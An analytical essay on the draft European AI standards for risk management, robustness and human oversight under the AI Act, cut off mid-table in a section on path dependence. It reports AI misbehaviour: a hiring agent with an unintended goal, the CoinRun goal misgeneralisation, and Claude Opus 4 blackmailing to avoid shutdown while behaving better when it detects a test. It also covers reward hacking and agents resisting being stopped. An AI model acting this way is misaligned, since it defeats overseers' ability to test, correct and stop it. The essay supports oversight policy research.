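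Article 9 of the Act itself requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, so a provider that could easily retrain its model should do so even if the software already meets a lenient criterion. The draft also calls for providers to take account of the state of the art, which it defines in the same way as the Commission's request. An employer that discriminates unlawfully is still liable under discrimination law, whatever the software provider's risk file contains.

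The European Commission may object to this part of the draft when it checks the finished standard for arbitrary choices. If two providers can set limits ten times apart and both comply, the standard seems unlikely to pass unless the unpublished clauses considerably narrow the range of allowed limits.

### Infringements of fundamental rights

Under prEN 18228, interference with fundamental rights can be psychological, societal or economic, and it counts as harm even if the person affected never finds out. In hiring, for example, applicants seldom learn why they were rejected, so a provider that only waits for complaints would miss most of the harm.

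"Interference" is also broader than "infringement". Under EU law, a government may interfere with some rights if the law allows it and the interference is proportionate. For example, police interfere with a suspect's privacy when they take fingerprints, but this is often legal. If all interference is harm, the provider has to decide in its risk criteria which interference is acceptable, a judgement that courts find difficult even after hearing both sides.

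JTC 21 has written an annex to help. The fuller table of contents in DIN's *Risikomanagement für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the German edition of the draft, shows that the annex covers who has a legal duty to respect fundamental rights, how far the protection of a right extends, and how to assess the extent of an interference. The annex is "informative", which in a standard means it offers guidance but sets no requirements.

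The gap it has to fill was already there when the AI Act was still a proposal. Marion Ho-Dac, a law professor at Artois University, pointed out at the time in *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the proposal and the Commission's draft request both linked standards to fundamental rights without explaining how the two should relate.

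Probability is also poorly suited to rights. The provider in the example accepts that its software will wrong 20 people a year, because 20 out of 20,000 is a small share. Each of the 20 could object that their right not to face discrimination does not depend on how well the software treated everyone else. Human recruiters also discriminate, probably more often, and no selection method has an error rate of zero. These are reasons to permit imperfect systems, but they don't settle whether the provider should accept wronging 20 people a year or 200.

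### Harms spread over many systems

A provider using prEN 18228 assesses one AI system at a time, so it can underestimate harm that several systems cause together. In the example, the software ends up wrongly rejecting 1% of applicants with an employment gap. Suppose an applicant with an employment gap applies to ten employers, each using a different company's software with the same error rate. If the ten systems make their mistakes independently, the chance that all ten wrongly reject the applicant is 0.01¹⁰, or practically zero. If all ten share the same flaw, perhaps because the companies built them on the same general-purpose model, the chance could be as high as 1%.

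Each provider would reach the same estimate in both cases, 1% of these applicants and severity 3. But the severity rating assumed that people can apply elsewhere, which is no longer true when the providers' systems share a flaw. A provider could discover this only by knowing how its competitors' systems fail.

Parts of the draft could still apply. It counts harm to "groups of persons" and "societal" interference with rights, and its definition of foreseeable misuse mentions interaction with other AI systems. A diligent provider might ask whether the model it builds on has known flaws that other products would share. But Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or development, or by providing technical information, and no single provider can make the hiring market more diverse.

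The draft's scope may also have become narrower. The catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* includes a Slovenian summary that seems to describe an earlier version. That summary mentions effects on individuals, organisations, the market and society, while the current English scope refers only to risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Dropping "organisations" makes sense, since the draft is no longer meant to manage their risks. It is less clear why "society" was also dropped. The AI Act has a separate concept of systemic risk, but applies it only to the most capable general-purpose models.

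### Severe harms with unknown probability

To estimate a risk in the product-safety sense, a provider needs some idea of how probable the harm is. It can estimate how often the software wrongly rejects applicants by testing it on a few thousand CVs and counting the errors, but it may have no cases to count for a severe harm that has never happened.

One example of this difficulty is a system that pursues a goal its developers did not intend. Suppose the hiring software is now an AI agent, a system that acts on its own over many steps, and it reads applications, writes to candidates and arranges interviews. Its developers trained it to fill vacancies quickly, but it learned the goal of having few open vacancies on record, so it sometimes closes vacancies that nobody has filled.

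The agent's unintended goal fits the definition of a hazard, because a potential source of harm need not involve any mistake by the user. The provider could therefore identify it when listing the system's risk-related characteristics or hazards. The draft's definition of an AI system, taken from the Act, also mentions "explicit or implicit objectives". The provider would not find the goal by looking at the intended purpose, and foreseeable misuse does not fit well either, since the employer is using the agent exactly as instructed.

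The remaining steps work well enough for the closed vacancies. The provider can check a sample of vacancies, estimate how often the agent closes one improperly, and require a person to approve each closure. The method works less well for a much more capable agent that might hide its actions or resist correction. Past incidents would be a poor guide to such an agent's behaviour, and tests could mislead because the agent might behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. The draft defines performance as a system's ability "to achieve its intended purpose". An agent could perform very well by this measure while pursuing another goal that requires the same behaviour during testing.

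The calculation would then be of little use, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the worst outcome is as bad as a million wrongful rejections, and the experts' estimates of its yearly probability range from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100. The expected harm would be equivalent to between 0.1 and 10,000 wrongful rejections a year, compared with 300 from the original software. The provider could defend calling the agent's unintended goal a trivial risk or by far the largest one in the file.

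When a medical-device maker cannot estimate the probability of a harm, ISO 14971 requires it to list the possible consequences and use that list to evaluate and control the risk. Severity alone can then justify a control. JTC 21 has borrowed other material from ISO 14971 and may have borrowed this rule too, but the public sample does not include the section on risk estimation. For anyone worried about loss of control, that section is probably the sample's most important omission.

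Defenders of the draft can also cite its use of risk scenarios. A provider can describe how an agent might come to evade its supervisors without knowing how likely this is, and can then look for points where a control would interrupt the sequence. Annex A gives about five pages of examples linking hazards to scenarios, hazardous situations and harms. Nothing public suggests that these examples are exhaustive, so a provider could choose to add an unintended goal to them. The logging draft also allows for risks that a provider has not identified before a system goes on the market. Where a harm would be irreversible, it requires the provider to keep logs until someone can identify and attribute the harm.

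This reply is reasonable, and it shows that the draft does not exclude unintended goals. It is a weaker reason to expect providers to look for them. A company has little incentive to add a frightening scenario to its own file, particularly one it cannot quantify, and an auditor may not object if the scenario is missing. Examples in the annex would help, because auditors could then ask why a provider had ignored them, but whether Annex A contains such an example is not public. The logs help investigators after the harm has happened, which is too late if the harm is irreversible.

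### The enquiry

The enquiry on prEN 18228 opened on 7 May 2026. Finland's standards body, SFS (2026), took comments from 10 May to 9 July. Germany's consultation ran from 11 September to 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). No result seems to have been published by early December.

If the enquiry succeeds, the draft could become a standard without further changes, because the temporary faster procedure lets CEN-CENELEC skip the formal vote and leave the comments for the next version. An expert who had objected to the definition of harm, or asked for a rule on unknown probabilities, would then have to wait for a second edition. If the draft fails, as the one for EN 18286 did at first, the working group will have to deal with the objections before the members vote again.

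CEN and CENELEC plan to publish the standard on 30 March 2027, eight months before the rules for hiring software and other Annex III systems start to apply. The Commission cited EN 18286 about three months after its adoption. At that pace, providers could have a cited risk management standard by the summer of 2027. That would leave little time for a second round of drafting before the rules apply.

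## How the standards define robustness

A risk estimate made before a product goes on sale is useful only if the system later behaves as it did in testing. The standards call this property robustness. ISO/IEC 22989, SC 42's vocabulary of AI terms, defines it as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". ISO/IEC 24029-3, a draft on testing neural networks, the layered statistical models behind most current AI, uses the same words (ISO/IEC, 2025).

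No system could meet this definition literally. A speech recogniser, for example, stops working when someone unplugs the microphone. A provider therefore has to choose which circumstances to test and which aspects of performance to measure. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) calls these two choices "robustness to what" and "robustness of what". The standards give much more guidance on the first choice than on the second.

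### Article 15 and the missing draft

Article 15(1) of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle. Article 15(4), which covers robustness, calls for systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Providers can achieve this with backups or fail-safe plans, among other means. If a system continues to learn after sale, the provider also has to limit feedback loops. Hiring software could create such a loop if it learned from hiring decisions that its own rankings had influenced.

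The European Commission added almost nothing to this in its request to the standards bodies. It asked for robustness specifications that "comprehensively cover all elements" of Article 15(4), but left the experts to work out what "as resilient as possible" means. Its instructions on accuracy are much more detailed.

The old draft covering both accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, got as far as a comment period that ended on 6 January 2026, according to its Serbian catalogue entry, ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* (2025). JTC 21 has since reassigned the number to transparency, though the German entry for CEN-CENELEC's Part 2 still has the old title.

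Part 5 of the series now covers robustness. CEN-CENELEC began the project on 4 August 2026, the same day it began Part 4, on accuracy. No draft of Part 5 seems to be public. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, less than seven months after the project began, so the Commission will probably have to extend or replace it.

The cybersecurity draft is further along. CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026) records that the draft went to enquiry on 7 May 2026, the same day as the risk management draft, and lists no later stage. According to the summary on StandICT.eu, a website about information technology standards, the draft covers attacks on training data and on pre-trained components, attacks on confidentiality, and "adversarial examples", which are inputs designed to make a model fail. ISO/IEC 24029-3 treats resistance to adversarial examples as part of robustness. In Europe, at least some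 of the requirements on adversarial examples will be in the cybersecurity standard, and Part 5 may deal mostly with unintended failures.

### Statistical, formal and empirical methods

Until Part 5 exists, the ISO/IEC 24029 series is the best guide to what it might contain. Part 1 is an overview of methods, and CEN/CENELEC adopted it unchanged as a European technical report, *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1:2023* (2023). Part 2 covers formal methods. Part 3 covers statistical methods and was still a draft when British experts received it for comment as BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 24029-3* (2026).

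In a statistical assessment, the provider compares the system's performance on normal inputs with its performance on altered ones. Suppose the hiring software from the previous section sorts 1,000 CVs into "interview" and "reject", and experts agree with 920 of its decisions. The provider then adds typing errors to the same CVs. The software now gets 30 of those 920 wrong but 20 of the other 80 right, which leaves 910 correct decisions. Its performance has dropped from 92% to 91%.

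ISO/IEC 24029-3 also allows a direct test of stability, in which the provider counts how many outputs change. In this example, 50 of the 1,000 outputs (5%) changed. A provider that tolerates a drop of two points would call the software robust, while one that allows 3% of outputs to change would not. The draft requires providers to set such thresholds before the test and justify them in writing, but it gives no numbers.

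The provider also has to describe the system's intended domain, the range of inputs it is designed for. If a system is designed to transcribe the German spoken in Germany, testing it with background noise is inside the domain, and testing it on Austrian German is outside. A change in who uses the system can also raise its average score without making it work better for anyone. If it gets 95% of men's words right and 85% of women's, its average is 90% when half the speakers are men and 93% when 80% are.

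Formal methods prove mathematically that a system has some property for a whole set of inputs, including untested ones. The provider first has to state exactly how the system should respond. Tamponi and colleagues note that these proofs also rest on restrictive assumptions. Empirical methods rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement. For example, engineers might drive a car around a test track and discuss what it did. These methods suit behaviour that is hard to express as a formula, but two groups of experts may disagree.

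Statistical methods can explore a wider range of conditions than proofs do and sometimes find a specific failure that engineers can study, but they cannot show that no failure exists. This limitation is most serious for AI agents, because each action changes the situation for the next one. ISO/IEC 24029-3 has a test for this called reachability, which checks whether an agent can get into a predefined set of states, such as a robot arm entering the space where people work. The draft warns that sampling can miss some of the sequences that lead there, and advises using it only when the range of possible outputs is small enough, whereas an agent that writes text and code has an enormous range.

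Even two similar systems can need quite different tests. Tamponi and colleagues compare two neural networks that look for disease in medical images. Researchers tested one, for kidney cancer, against six kinds of adversarial attack, each at three strengths. They trained the other on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones, to see whether it would work in a different population. Tamponi and colleagues conclude that general standards will leave providers too much room for arbitrary choices. Like Gornet, they propose standards for particular fields, but they also want a shared collection of test methods that experts can update faster than a standard.

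### A worked example of local robustness

Formal methods often aim to prove local robustness, which means that small changes to one particular input do not change the output. If *f* is the system, *x* the input and *d* a measure of distance between inputs, the system is locally robust at *x* when

*f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*) for every *x′* with *d*(*x*, *x′*) ≤ ε.

The number ε (epsilon) sets how large a change the guarantee covers. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, gives the example of a system that recognises a car in a photograph and should still recognise it in every version of the picture rotated by 5 degrees.

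A very simple version of the hiring software shows how a proof works. It scores each applicant's skills as *s* and continuity of employment as *c*, and invites everyone whose total, 3*s* + 4*c*, is at least 5. Distance is measured in a straight line on a graph of *s* and *c*. Moving a distance ε on that graph can change the total by at most 5ε, because √(3² + 4²) = 5. For ε = 0.3, the total can change by at most 1.5.

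| Applicant | *s* | *c* | 3*s* + 4*c* | Decision | Distance to the other decision | Locally robust at ε = 0.3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 7.0 | Invite | 0.40 | Yes |
| Ben | 1 | 0.55 | 5.2 | Invite | 0.04 | No |
| Carla | 1 | 0.1 | 3.4 | Reject | 0.32 | Yes |

Ana's total cannot fall below 5.5, so no change within the limit can make her lose the interview. The proof covers infinitely many altered versions of her data, which no amount of sampling could do. At ε = 0.5 the proof would fail because, for example, her total would be 4.5 if *s* fell to 0.7 and *c* to 0.6.

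The guarantee for Ana does not cover Ben, who could lose his interview because of a tiny error in his data. AESIA warns about this limitation and suggests making the local tests as extensive as possible. A provider could report the share of applicants for whom the guarantee holds, but that share would describe only the people in the sample. The guarantee also covers only small errors in *s* and *c*, within the chosen distance. It gives no protection if the software misreads a foreign diploma and sets *s* to zero.

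Carla's case is more troubling because local robustness guarantees that a decision is stable, whether or not it is right. Carla is as skilled as Ana, but the software rejects her because she took several years off work. Her total cannot rise above 4.9, so the proof certifies that this rejection is robust.

The calculation is much harder for a real neural network because its output depends on the inputs in a more complicated way, but the result means the same thing.

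### What the performance measure leaves out

Under ISO/IEC 24029-3, before testing robustness, the provider must already have a measure of performance, defined as how well the system processes its inputs to produce outputs. The robustness test then checks whether the measured level holds up. If the measure scores the wrong behavior as good, a robust system will keep behaving that way. For example, if the experts who judged the 1,000 CVs shared the software's bias against career breaks, rejecting Carla would count as correct.

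Engineers know that measures can be misleading. Tamponi and colleagues point out that a filter for children's videos should block harmful ones even if it also blocks some good ones, while a shop may accept false alarms from a system that catches most thieves. In both cases, people can watch a video and say what the right answer was. It is much harder for them to judge the work of an agent that spends hours on a task with many acceptable solutions.

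The European Commission's instructions on accuracy leave room to address this problem. The Commission defines accuracy as a system's capability to perform "the task for which it has been designed", and warns against confusing this with statistical accuracy, which is only one possible metric. It also wants providers to validate the effectiveness of the metrics they choose. JTC 21 could use Part 4 to require evidence that a metric reflects the task, which would give robustness tests a sounder basis.

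Even a good metric is not enough if the tests miss the conditions where it matters. In goal misgeneralisation, for example, a system remains competent in new conditions but pursues a goal its developers did not intend. The wrong goal goes unnoticed during training because it leads to the same behaviour as the intended one.

The classic demonstration is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges monsters and pits to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level because it had learned to go right, which had always earned the reward in training.

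The agent was not robust by the ISO/IEC definition, because its performance, measured in coins collected, fell sharply under new circumstances. The example therefore does not show that the definition is wrong. A provider that moved the coin during testing would have found the problem with the ordinary statistical method. It would have missed it if it had only changed the colour of the walls or added more monsters, because running to the end would still have earned the coin.

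The provider therefore has to think of a situation where the intended goal and the learned goal lead to different behaviour. ISO/IEC 24029-3 calls for providers to derive their tests from the intended domain, for instance by listing kinds of weather and lighting for a self-driving car, and to add problems they observe in use. This is a good way to find conditions that make the task harder, but it is less likely to find a change like moving the coin, which revealed what the agent had learned to do without making the task harder.

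Providers also cannot tell from a drop in performance what kind of failure occurred. An agent that falls into a pit and an agent that runs past the coin both score zero. The second could be more dangerous in a real product, because it can use all its skills to pursue the wrong goal. Providers would learn more from a test report that described both how often the system failed and what it did when it failed.

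### Systems that can recognise a test

Unlike the CoinRun agent, some language models can tell that they are being tested, or at least write that they are, and they behave differently when they do. Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic reported an example in *Agentic Misalignment* in June 2025. They gave Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's most capable public model, control of a fictional company's email. The messages revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. The researchers counted how often the model tried to blackmail him.

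In one version of the experiment, the researchers told the model to consider first whether the situation was a test or real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was in a test. A laboratory that saw only the second kind of run would have recorded less than an eighth of the blackmail rate in the first. The scenario was artificial, and the model's written reasoning may not show what drove its behaviour. The researchers also did not control which conclusion the model reached, so some other difference between the runs could explain part of the gap.

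An assessment based on a drop in performance can miss a model that behaves well when it detects a test but worse in ordinary use. The provider compares the model's performance on normal and altered inputs, but presents both in a test. If the model detects the test each time, it will do well on both, and the measured drop will be close to zero. The model would still not be robust under the definition, because "any circumstances" includes ordinary use.

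ISO/IEC 24029-3 requires providers to regularly collect data from actual use and check it against the thresholds they set before release. If a system fails in 1% of tests and 6% of real cases, the provider will know that something is wrong, even if it cannot tell why. This works for failures that are common and easy to recognise, but not for rare ones that do serious damage the first time they happen.

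### Why standards writers want repeatable tests

Standards writers have good reason to be cautious about requiring tests for unintended goals, which alignment researchers might want in a robustness standard. Failing a test in a standard can keep a product off the market, so an authority in Poland and a laboratory in Portugal must be able to run the test and reach the same conclusion. If the result depends on which expert designed the scenario, a provider that fails can reasonably object that it would have passed another expert's test.

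*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that even ordinary AI tests have trouble meeting this condition, because many models give different outputs when someone enters the same input twice. Engineers can often prevent this by fixing the random numbers, hardware and software versions, but then the test no longer resembles real use. The paper proposes that laboratories should look for "stability of measured properties under controlled variation" instead of identical outputs. Bisconti is one of the experts involved in CEN-CENELEC's transparency draft.

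Under their scheme, a laboratory first measures the system with everything fixed, then varies the conditions in controlled ways and reports how much the results change. Providers would supply a ready-made test environment so that others could repeat the tests. Suppose one laboratory gives an agent 1,000 tasks and records 40 failures, and another records 46. No two transcripts match, but the estimated failure rates of 4.0% and 4.6% agree within their margins of error, which are each a little over one percentage point. If the limit were 5%, neither laboratory could be confident that the system met it without running more tasks, because both margins extend above 5%.

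This proposal makes tests of language models and agents much more practical to standardise. Bisconti and Galisai also look beyond typing errors and noise, suggesting that standards could require providers to analyse known types of failure, including reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. They would also have teams independent of the developers attack the system, and have the test scenarios updated periodically. They acknowledge that none of this solves AI safety "in the abstract".

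But a stable measurement can still be misleading. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, two laboratories could both measure a blackmail rate of 6.5% and both be wrong about what the model does in real use. Repeatability may make this worse, because once a test is public, developers can train on it, deliberately or by accident, and a model may learn to recognise it.

Part 5 could reduce this problem by standardizing the method and keeping the individual scenarios secret. Approved laboratories would draw new scenarios from the same collection each time and compare failure rates, as Bisconti and Galisai propose. But a small company could not run the exact test itself before paying for an assessment, and someone would have to fund and guard the collection.

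## How the standards define human oversight

Someone supervising an AI system may notice a fault that tests missed and step in. Article 14 of the AI Act therefore requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The European Commission asked for a standard covering every element of the article but did not explain any of them. Its request also refers to special oversight requirements for particular sectors, but the section it cites contains none.

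JTC 21 covers human oversight mainly in prEN 18229-3, a draft that Germany published for comment on 7 August 2026, with a deadline of 7 October. AESIA, the Spanish agency, also has a guideline on Article 14 for providers, but it dates from December 2025 and refers to the old draft that combined oversight with logging and transparency.

### The five abilities in Article 14

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* lists five things that a provider must enable the person overseeing an AI system to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". For the hiring agent described earlier, which reads applications, writes to candidates and arranges interviews, that person could be a recruiter.

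The recruiter must be able to understand what the agent can and cannot do and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. If the agent often misreads foreign diplomas, the recruiter needs to know this and see which applications the errors might affect.

The next ability is "to remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. This wording is weak, because a warning on the screen might satisfy it even if the recruiter keeps accepting every recommendation.

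The recruiter must also be able to interpret the output correctly. A score of 80 could mean that an applicant has an 80% chance of being suitable, or that they did better than 80% of the others.

The recruiter must be free to disregard, override or reverse any output, or not to use the agent at all. Disregarding a recommendation is easy, but a rejection is harder to reverse if the candidate has already read it and taken another job.

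Finally, the recruiter must be able to intervene or to halt the agent "in a safe state", with a stop button or something similar. For a machine tool, a safe state usually means that nothing is moving, but its meaning is less obvious for the agent. If the recruiter stops the agent after it has cancelled an interview but before it has booked a new one, the candidate has no interview.

A provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Under Article 26, the deployer has to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. But the Commission's request for standards covers only Articles 9 to 15, 17 and 43, so none of the requested standards is meant to set how many overseers a deployer needs or how long each decision should take.

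Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum authorities. If each reviewer overlooks 30% of false matches, 9% will get past both when they work independently, compared with 30% when the second reviewer simply agrees with the first.

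### What the European drafts add

Article 14 does not mention how much time the overseer has. But according to its table of contents, CEN-CENELEC's oversight draft has providers identify risk scenarios and then a "reaction timeframe", presumably how quickly someone must act to prevent the harm. The draft also has clauses on overload and on cases where nobody could intervene in real time.

The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. A recruiter could check a sample of the agent's decisions at the end of the day, step in when the software flags a doubtful one, or watch every decision as it happens.

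The draft also has a clause on testing for automation bias, which could make Article 14's requirement much stronger. Suppose a provider includes 100 wrongly rejected applications in a set of 1,000 and gives the set to two groups of recruiters. The group working without the agent's recommendations finds 80 of the 100, and the group that sees the recommendations finds 50. The difference of 30 percentage points measures how much the recommendations impaired the recruiters' judgment.

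Someone would still have to decide how large a difference is acceptable. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) identifies this as an unsolved problem, because there is no clear standard for when oversight is effective or when an overseer understands a system well enough. The provider would also be testing its own volunteers, who may be less tired than a customer's staff at the end of a work week. The two clauses on automation bias take up at most one page of the draft, while the rules for biometric identification take up more than two.

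Those biometric rules include a clause on keeping the reviewers independent, which addresses the problem of the second reviewer who just agrees.

The draft logging standard, prEN 18229-1, went to enquiry in May 2026. It supports oversight by giving deployers a record they can use to monitor the system. CEN-CENELEC defines an "event" broadly enough to include an expected change that does not happen, so a log could show that nobody opened an application the software had flagged. A log could also show that a recruiter approved 50 rejections in a minute, but it cannot show whether a recruiter who spent two minutes on an application thought about it.

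### Controllability in the international standards

ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), known as TS 8200, treats control mainly as an engineering problem and calls controllability "a technical prerequisite of human oversight". A system is controllable if it shows its state to a controller well enough for the controller to act, and if it accepts and executes the controller's instructions.

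TS 8200 defines a safe state as one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. All other states are unsafe, including uncertain ones. In an "out of control state", the system cannot receive or carry out feasible instructions, for example because it has lost its connection. The list of causes also includes "system defection", which may be a mistranslation of "defect".

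These definitions work best when engineers can list a system's states in advance. TS 8200 acknowledges that they cannot list every state of a system that uses deep learning, the technique behind today's language models. On a strict reading, an agent doing something nobody anticipated is therefore in an unsafe state until someone examines what it is doing.

Engineers could use TS 8200 to solve the problem of the cancelled interview. It defines a "transaction" as a set of operations with certain properties, including that either all the operations happen or none do. If cancelling and rebooking form one transaction, pressing the stop button cannot leave the candidate without an interview.

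TS 8200 is less useful for protecting people's rights. In one of its examples, a system wrongly blocks a loan because it overestimates the risk of default. TS 8200 counts this as a failure but not necessarily an unsafe state. It could treat the wrongful rejection of a job applicant the same way, although the European risk management draft may count that rejection as a harm.

The controller in TS 8200 can be a person or "another external agent", which could be software, whereas Article 14 requires natural persons. TS 8200 also treats a controllable AI system as two systems, one that does the work and one that controls it. This is sensible for agents because a separate program could cut off the hiring agent's access to email without its cooperation.

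SC 42 is extending TS 8200 with ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025). It will cover a system's whole life cycle, whereas Article 14 concerns oversight during use. National bodies began voting on the draft on 24 November 2025, and ETUC gives 19 February 2026 as the end of the ballot. Portail Qualité lists the standard as still under development.

The table compares what three of these texts assume about the person in charge.

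| | Article 14 | prEN 18229-3 | TS 8200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Not mentioned | Clauses on reaction time and overload | Handing over control should take a reasonable time |
| Competence | The provider enables understanding, and the deployer chooses the person | Training material, plus competency rules for biometric reviewers | The controller is authorised, but need not be human |
| Information | The system's limits, and help with interpreting its output | Support for interpreting output | The system's current state |
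| Response to a stop command | The system halts in a safe state | A clause on moving to a safe state | The system executes instructions unless it is out of control |

### Whether people can do the job

In a 2022 article, Ben Green of the University of Michigan reviewed 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are generally unable to do what such policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies lend legitimacy to faulty algorithms, since an agency can point to the human supervisor instead of fixing the software. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to democratic review.

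More recent experiments support his doubts about people's ability. In 2025, Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose job candidates for 16 occupations with the help of a simulated AI. The researchers controlled the quality of the CVs and varied the candidates' apparent race. Without AI, or with recommendations that favoured no group, participants chose candidates of each race at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, in up to 90% of cases.

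Some participants followed the biased recommendations even though they considered them poor. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand made people 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes about the job. Making people aware of a bias therefore seems to help, but much less than the AI's recommendations hurt. The participants were not making real hires. A professional recruiter might be more careful, but would also have more applications to get through.

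In 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all been trained to use AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with access to a language model's advice. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those who received correct advice.

The trained professionals in the trial missed many of the errors that Article 14 expects an overseer to catch. The trial does not show that AI made the doctors worse, because every group used it. Part of the difference between the groups could be the benefit that the other doctors got from correct advice.

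These studies concern people who receive one recommendation at a time and have a moment to consider it. People supervising an agent also have to cope with the volume of its actions.

### How much one person can check

Suppose the hiring agent takes 240 actions an hour, or one every 15 seconds, and a recruiter needs 90 seconds to check an action properly. The recruiter can check 40 actions an hour, a sixth of the total. Checking everything would take six recruiters for one agent and 60 for ten, so the company might as well do without the agents.

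Suppose that 1% of the agent's actions are improper, or about 19 of the 1,920 it takes in an eight-hour day. Suppose also that a recruiter recognises 70% of improper actions in a proper check but only 10% in a 15-second glance, and that the alert software flags 320 actions a day, including 80% of the improper ones. The table shows what one recruiter could catch with each type of measure in the European draft. All the figures are invented.

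| Measure | Actions checked per day | Improper actions among them | Caught | Missed in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring, 15 seconds each | 1,920 | 19.2 | 1.9 | 17.3 |
| Retrospective review of a random sample, 90 seconds each | 320 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 17.0 |
| Alert-triggered intervention, 90 seconds each | 320 | 15.4 | 10.8 | 8.4 |

Alerts work best here by a wide margin. They also shift much of the oversight from the recruiter to the alert software, which determines what the recruiter sees. About four improper actions a day never reach the recruiter. Since 95% of the alerts are false alarms, the recruiter may get used to dismissing them, so the 70% recognition rate could fall.

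Continuous monitoring catches the fewest improper actions, although it sounds like the most demanding measure. A provider that chose it could truthfully say that a person watches everything the agent does. The clause on overload could prevent this if it requires providers to compare the overseer's workload with the time each check takes.

A company can also reduce the number of checks by limiting what the agent may do. If the agent can draft rejections but not send them, the recruiter can concentrate on the few hundred drafts and ignore the thousand times the agent opened a file. However, the agent then saves the company less time.

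### Oversight in alignment research

In the cases so far, the overseer could recognise an improper action if given enough time. Alignment researchers also study cases where more time would not be enough. For example, a recruiter who can judge a rejection letter may be unable to judge a new scoring formula that the agent wrote, even with a week to study it. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods of supervising work that people cannot fully judge on their own.

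One such method is debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides which is right. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested it in 2024 with questions about stories that only the models could read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. The result is encouraging, but the models could quote the story to support their arguments, and many real tasks have no such evidence.

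Researchers also use oversight during training, when people's judgements help determine what a model learns. If people approve work that only looks good, the model may learn to produce more of it. Article 14 does not deal with this problem because it applies when a system is in use, and by then the model may already have learned to produce such work. ISO/IEC 42105 could cover it, since its scope includes the whole life cycle.

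Another aim is corrigibility, which means that a system accepts correction and does not try to prevent people from changing it or shutting it down. A stop button alone does not make a system corrigible. Suppose an agent tries to maximise its score, gets one point for each vacancy it fills and expects to fill 50 more. If someone stops it, it gets none of those 50 points, so it has a reason to avoid being stopped.

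The developers could give the agent points for being stopped. If it expects to earn 50 points by carrying on, it will still prefer to carry on when offered 40, but when offered 60 it will prefer to be stopped and might misbehave to make that happen. It is indifferent only at exactly 50, and that number changes whenever the agent's expected score does. Nate Soares and colleagues described this difficulty in 2015. Today's language models do not simply maximise a score, so the example exaggerates the problem, but some have interfered with oversight in experiments.

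No public part of the European drafts requires a provider to show that its system is corrigible, or that people can supervise work they cannot judge. TS 8200 comes closest, because it makes accepting instructions a condition of controllability and has a section on testing controllability. Such a test can show that the stop button works when pressed, but not whether the agent would act to keep people from wanting to press it, for instance by leaving bad news out of its reports.

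This omission is easy to defend under the Commission's definition of the state of the art, because methods such as debate are still experimental. But a standard could require simpler measures, such as keeping the stop mechanism where the agent cannot alter it, or barring an agent from tasks whose results its overseers cannot check. TS 8200 already separates the AI from the system that controls it, which is a step towards the first measure.

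Article 14 may be more demanding than the draft. It requires that people can "effectively" oversee a system, which they probably cannot do if they cannot tell good work from bad. But once the Commission cites the oversight standard, a provider that follows it will be presumed to conform with Article 14. An authority that thinks the overseers do not understand the agent's work would then have to prove that their oversight is ineffective.

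## How earlier standards became hard to change

Once companies and auditors have arranged their work around the first standard that gives a presumption of conformity, a better one may come too late to displace it. Economists have studied how early and sometimes accidental choices shape later outcomes since the 1980s, and they call this path dependence. They mostly studied competing products, but the history of a few older standards helps show how far the idea applies to definitions.

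### Arthur's model of two technologies

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), by the economist W. Brian Arthur, presents the best-known model of how a whole market can settle on one technology for reasons that have little to do with its quality. Arthur had already worked out the same model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983).

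Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. People choose between them one at a time, in random order, as their old equipment wears out, and each choice is permanent. Half of them, whom Arthur calls R-agents, naturally prefer A, and the other half, the S-agents, prefer B. Each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, perhaps because its makers learn from experience.

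| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-agent | *a*ᴿ + *r* × *n*ᴬ | *b*ᴿ + *r* × *n*ᴮ |
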